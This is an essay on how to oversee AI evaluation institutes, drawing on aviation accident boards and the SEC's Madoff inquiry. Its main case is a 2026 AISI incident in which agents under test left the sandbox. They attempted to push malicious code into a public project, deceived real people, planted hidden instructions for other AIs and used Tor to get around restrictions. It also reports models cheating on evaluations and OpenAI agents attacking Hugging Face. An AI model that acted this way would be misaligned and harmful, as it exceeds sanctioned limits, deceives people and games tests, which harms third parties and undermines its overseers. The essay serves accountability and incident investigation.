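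Fixed terms are harder to guarantee in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. CAISI's director has far less power, so the ruling might not apply, but a law protecting that director would probably be challenged in court. Congress could more safely require the administration to give it written reasons for any dismissal. This requirement would not have slowed Burns's removal, but the official reason would have been on record instead of being left to rumour.

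A duty to publish would have mattered more in June 2026. The law could require the institute to publish a summary of every evaluation within 90 days, unless a named official certified in writing that a particular passage would help attackers. Officials could still abuse this exception, but they would have to do so separately for each report. The institute would also have to publish the number of summaries it had withheld, so if it completed 12 evaluations and published three summaries, Congress would know that nine were missing.

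### Who can look at secret findings?

Government auditors have the most secure independence. The head of the US Government Accountability Office serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot simply dismiss them. The head of Britain's National Audit Office serves for ten years as an officer of the House of Commons. Either office could check whether an institute followed its own testing plan or delayed bad news. But British law stops the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of policy, and both offices would need outside experts to judge the testing itself.

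Inspectors general work inside American departments and can demand documents quickly, but they are easier to remove than the head of GAO. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. An inspector general can therefore usefully investigate CAISI's staff, but would be less reliable in investigating a dispute between CAISI and the White House.

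The usual way to check secret findings is to let a small group of legislators see classified material. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies. The prime minister and the committee could extend its work to AISI's secret findings without a new act, by amending the memorandum that lists what it oversees. The committee would probably need technical staff, because its members would find classified test results as hard to judge as ministers do.

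The government can also obstruct this committee. The prime minister can keep passages out of its reports on security grounds. Its report on Russian interference reached the prime minister in October 2019 but was not published until July 2020, after an election. In 2025 the committee complained that the Cabinet Office controlled its staff and resources, even though the committee oversees part of that department's work. The Cabinet Office is now also AISI's parent department, so the committee would need its own budget before it could check AISI convincingly.

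Secrecy also limits what legislators can do with what they learn. A cleared committee can press officials in private, but it can't give voters the information they would need to press those officials themselves. In 2011 Ron Wyden, a member of the US Senate's intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be angry when they discovered how the government was interpreting a surveillance law, but he could not tell them what he knew. They found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the mass collection of phone records.

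The best arrangement is therefore to split each finding into a public part and a secret part, and to keep the secret part small. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August 2026 about its limits on access to advanced models and asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. An institute could likewise publish that a model's safeguards had failed and put the method of attack in a classified annex. H.R. 9363 has no such provision for its annual report.

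Too much secrecy can also keep a warning from the people who need it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, America's nuclear regulator ordered plants to prepare for losing large parts of their equipment and shared the confidential measures with NISA, which did not pass them on to TEPCO. Japan's parliamentary commission thought the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed the measures on and TEPCO had acted on them. Whoever reviews an AI institute's secret findings should therefore check who received each finding, as well as whether keeping it secret was right.

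### How independence can protect poor work

If the law stops ministers from changing an institute's reports, they cannot correct a bad one, and a director with a secure term can ignore fair criticism along with unfair pressure. In the earlier calculation, an independent institute that found 80% of dangers led to action on 32% of all dangers. If its testing declined until it found only half, that share would fall to 20%. Ministers might not notice the decline, and if they complained, the institute could call it interference.

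The law can avoid much of the conflict between independence and oversight by treating an institute's findings and its performance differently. Nobody outside the institute should be able to alter or delay a particular finding for political reasons. Outsiders should be free to test the institute's performance, for example by planting faults or re-reading its logs, and to publish the scores. A minister who dislikes a report on one company's model could then order a review of the institute's detection rate, but could not order the institute to change its conclusion about that model.

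The timing of such reviews also needs protection, because a government could otherwise open one whenever a report embarrassed it, and staff would soon learn to avoid embarrassing it. Reviews at fixed intervals, by reviewers a parliamentary committee appoints, would make this harder. A minister could still ask for an extra review, but should have to give the committee a reason unrelated to which company the institute had criticised.

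An independent institute's director must also be removable. In November 2025 the OBR accidentally put its budget forecast online before the chancellor's speech. After an investigation, the chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within days of the mistake. It was a security failure, and his departure did not require the OBR to change its forecast. An AI institute's director should be equally at risk of losing the job after a serious testing failure, although such failures are harder to spot than an early publication.

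## Who investigates when the evaluator itself fails?

Someone has to establish what went wrong in a serious failure before anyone can decide whether a director should lose their job over it. When AISI had a failure in July 2026, it did most of the investigation itself.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven AI models try to solve a hacking challenge on them. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went outside the challenge and acted on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The most serious of these 19 actions were part of an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people, planted hidden instructions for other AI systems, and left notes that later agents found and used.

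| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, but that figure is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. Most of the misbehavior belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and some later agents built on what an earlier one had left.

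The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the alert may have come three days after the first action. It also depended partly on luck, because the agent was using Tor to get around a website's restrictions. If the agent had found another way, the alert might have come later or not at all.

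AISI found no real-world harm, and outsiders deserve much of the credit for that. A volunteer maintainer of the software project rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it in a secure environment.

AISI blamed several of its own choices. It had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it says was common practice among evaluators. The agents had no instructions to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. Some prompts contained a mistake that made the challenge appear impossible to solve within its limits, although other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. No system monitored the runs in real time. AISI had judged these risks acceptable for earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

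### A fast disclosure and a slow outside review

AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By then it had told GitHub, the website where most of the activity took place, and contacted other affected parties. AISI deserves credit for the speed and detail of its disclosure, since it could have declared the matter secret to avoid embarrassment.

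But AISI chose which facts to publish and decided what had caused the incident before any outsider had examined it. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), published two days later, relied on AISI's own post. In that post, AISI also calls itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", a judgement that someone outside AISI should make.

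On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI announced that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is less serious than deceiving strangers, but it is a sign that models will ignore the limits their testers intended. An outside investigator might have begun by asking whether anyone reconsidered those models' open internet access after this finding. AISI did not say in its post on the incident who was responsible for reviewing that risk or what they knew.

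AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, the non-profit evaluator, conduct an independent review, and that the two were still working out its scope. AISI had also begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. By late November, almost four months later, AISI's list of posts included neither the review nor a separate report on the audit, though both may be under way.

In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, AISI said it had paused its riskiest cyber tests and could now resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring of evaluations as they run, and changed how it designs them. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped with the work. Its involvement gives some reassurance about the quality of the repairs, although helping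 to fix a system is different from judging the people who ran it.

On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a second follow-up, which investigated why the model had behaved as it did. Researchers simulated the situation by giving Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far, then either letting it continue or asking whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express reported in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that rewriting the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks.

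*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models produced similar results. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

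This research is useful, but it explains the model's failure and leaves AISI's management mostly unexamined. Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day and said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI has a reason to emphasise the model's faults and Anthropic the test's, though both could be right. Nobody without a stake in the answer has yet published a view on how much the model and the test each contributed.

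### An accident board that can criticise the regulator

American aviation had the same problem 90 years earlier. In May 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting. The Bureau of Air Commerce investigated, although it also ran the radio beacons pilots navigated by, and found fault mainly with the airline. A Senate committee reinvestigated and blamed the bureau's navigation aids.

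Today the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such crashes. Congress created it in 1967 within the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, the FAA. A 1974 law made the board fully independent, on the grounds that it could not properly investigate a department it belonged to. The president appoints its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can come from the same party.

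After a plane crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board sends a team that can examine the wreckage and demand records. It also invites the FAA, the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to contribute technical staff, because they know the aircraft best. These "parties" help establish the facts and can propose conclusions, but they cannot send lawyers or insurers, and they do not write the final analysis. The board usually publishes preliminary facts after about a month, and its members vote on the probable cause one or two years later, whereas AISI named the causes in its own case after a week.

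The NTSB cannot fine anyone, change a rule or decide who is legally liable. People suing for damages cannot use its report as evidence, although they can use much of the factual material that investigators collect. These limits give companies less reason to keep their engineers from talking to investigators.

The board's separation from the FAA mattered after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. Within six weeks, the NTSB disclosed that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the same airport more than 15,000 times since late 2021, according to data the FAA already had. A year after the crash, the board found that the causes included the FAA's placement of the helicopter route and its failure to act on the evidence, findings that an FAA team would have had to make about its own managers.

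The NTSB has made more than 15,000 recommendations, and by its own count recipients have adopted about 80% of them. The transportation secretary has 90 days to answer each one addressed to the department and must give reasons for refusing. As with AISI's advice to developers, a high adoption rate may partly reflect easy requests, and difficult ones can take years. In 1996 a fuel tank exploded on a Boeing 747, killing 230 people. Within months the board asked the FAA to reduce flammable vapour in tanks, but the FAA did not require this until 2008.

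The arrangement has weaknesses. A RAND study commissioned by the board warned that companies facing lawsuits might use their place in an investigation to protect themselves. The board's members are also not fully independent of the president. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

### How an inspector general reconstructed the Madoff failure

The NTSB investigates events that everybody knows have happened. An evaluator's worst failures may instead involve many years of warnings that nobody followed up. The best-known inquiry into such a failure concerned the SEC, the American financial regulator.

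Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme that took in billions of dollars from investors until he confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, then investigated why the agency had missed the fraud. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. They finished in August 2009, less than nine months after they began.

Kotz found that the SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. It had conducted three examinations and two investigations but had never made the obvious check of asking an independent party whether Madoff's trades had taken place. One team drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data, then decided not to send it because the response would take too long to review. Two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time and didn't know it until he told them.

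The most detailed complaint came in 2005 from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who listed about 30 warning signs. The investigators who received it were inexperienced and soon doubted Markopolos. In 2006 Madoff gave them his account number at the clearing house that holds shares for brokers, but nobody used it to check whether he owned the shares. He later told Kotz that he had expected to be caught within days.

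Kotz found no evidence of bribes or of interference by senior officials. This made the report more useful, because firing a corrupt official would not have changed the SEC's methods. An investigator at an AI institute could check test logs and emails for similar failures, such as a promising attack that a tester abandoned, a question for the developer that a manager never sent, or two teams that each had half of the information needed to spot a problem.

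An inspector general has better access to staff and files than most outsiders, and can recommend discipline. The SEC disciplined eight employees over Madoff and dismissed none. But Kotz began only after investors had lost their money, although any of the six complaints could have justified an earlier investigation. His own position also came into question when another agency's inspector general found that he and Markopolos had become friends, and could not establish whether the friendship began before the investigation.

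### Why honest mistakes need protection

Emails and logs show what people did but often not why, so an investigator needs staff to talk. Staff may also know about mistakes that left no record.

Suppose a tester has made a mistake that will come to light with probability q if the tester keeps quiet. Let H be the penalty for a hidden mistake that others discover, and R the penalty for one that the tester reports. A tester who thinks only of the penalty will report when:

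R < qH

If the penalty is the same for reporting a mistake as for being caught hiding one, R equals H, and hiding a mistake is the better choice unless discovery is certain. If one hidden mistake in ten is discovered, the penalty for reporting has to be less than a tenth of the penalty for being caught. Mistakes in AI testing can stay hidden for years, so q is probably low, and even a mild penalty for reporting could be enough to keep people silent. The institute can also widen the gap between the two penalties by punishing concealment more heavily than the mistake itself.

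In 2001, a new Danish law required air traffic controllers to report certain incidents, made it an offence not to, and protected those who reported from punishment. In the first year, reports rose from about 15 to more than 900, so most of these incidents had presumably gone unrecorded before. The figures don't show how much of the increase was due to the protection and how much to the duty to report, and similar laws might do less in a profession where incidents are harder to define.

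The protection should cover only honest mistakes. An institute could exclude crimes and deliberate violations, as the American reporting system for pilots does. It should also exclude altering a log, hiding a finding and accepting favours from a developer. Carelessness is harder to classify. Safety specialists use a substitution test, in which they ask whether a competent colleague with the same training and information might have done the same thing.

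Most of the AISI testers involved in July would probably pass that test, because leaving internet access open was the institute's normal practice. The managers who could have changed the practice are less certain to pass, because AISI had already found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. That depends on what each of them knew, which only an investigator with access to their emails could establish.

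Protecting employees should not excuse the institute from explaining itself or leave victims without a remedy. A report can leave out a tester's name and still include the fact that nobody had reviewed a risk for months. If an agent had succeeded in damaging the software project, the project's owners would have needed the facts to claim compensation, whatever happened to the testers.

### What should start an inquiry when no harm followed?

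Without a rule for when to investigate, the decision rests with the people who have the most to lose from an investigation. Aviation partly solves this by requiring airlines to notify the NTSB immediately of listed events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. The board can also open a full investigation into a near miss, as it did in 2023 when a cargo plane coming in to land at Austin, Texas, passed within 200 feet of an airliner taking off on the same runway.

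An AI institute's list could include any action by an agent under test against a real person or outside system, and any theft or leak of a model or a secret finding. It should also include evidence of a major testing failure, such as testers overlooking a simple planted fault, or outsiders quickly finding a serious weakness in a safeguard that the institute had reported as sound. Any warning that officials held back past the deadline for passing it on should be on the list as well.

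Opening a full inquiry for every entry on the list would produce too many. A sensible way to choose is to count the safeguards that remained between the event and the harm. If each safeguard independently stops 90% of attempts, one event in 100 causes harm when two remain, and one in ten does when only one remains. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. By this measure, the July incident deserved a full outside inquiry even though nobody was hurt.

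Someone outside the institute also has to hear about the event. After a much larger incident at OpenAI, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, complained that reporting was still voluntary, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* describes these as covering how to contain an incident and support the people affected, which is a different task from finding out why it happened.

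### Who could investigate AISI?

Few organisations have the skill to investigate an AI institute, and most of those have dealings with it.

| Candidate | Relevant skill | Ties to AISI |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Runs similar evaluations | Uses AISI's testing software |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Computer security | Helped AISI to repair its systems |
| Foreign AI institutes | Run similar evaluations | Test models jointly with AISI |
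| University researchers | Varies, often high | Some hold AISI grants |
| National Audit Office | Audit, little AI expertise | None of importance |

METR has the most investigative experience. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which The Indian Express called the most comprehensive account of the incident. But OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, which concentrated on one week of the two months the agents had been active. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI models his team used to analyse the records were "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

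Anthropic had even more control over a later METR report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the report, that it redacted nothing, and that they did not change their conclusions. That reflects well on both sides in this case, but a reviewer who needs the subject's permission to publish has a weaker position than the NTSB or an inspector general. If METR does review AISI, the terms should be public, and AISI should be able to veto only passages that would help attackers.

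METR also runs tests similar to those of the institute it would be judging, so it may be inclined to accept a risky practice as normal. METR (2026) did say that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR is also in great demand, since Anthropic has signed an agreement for it to investigate four of Anthropic's own incidents. If one small non-profit investigates OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, its blind spots will affect all three inquiries.

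A better arrangement would separate control of the inquiry from technical expertise, as the NTSB does. An experienced accident investigator or judge with no history in AI could lead the inquiry, decide its scope and sign the report. Technical staff from METR, universities and foreign institutes could work under that person's direction after declaring their ties. AISI and the developer would supply records and engineers. They would not write the findings, but could publish their objections alongside them.

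Britain recently set up an independent body to investigate failures in English health care. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in 2023, does not assign blame, and the law limits who can see what staff tell it. Within two years, a review for the government threatened its independence by recommending that it move into the health care regulator.

Incidents at AISI alone would not give a permanent board enough work, but incidents across the whole industry might. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents. A board that investigated developers as well as AISI would have regular work, and its staff would develop skills they could not gain from a single inquiry. It would need a legal right to demand records, because a developer could otherwise choose which week of records investigators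 may see, as OpenAI did.
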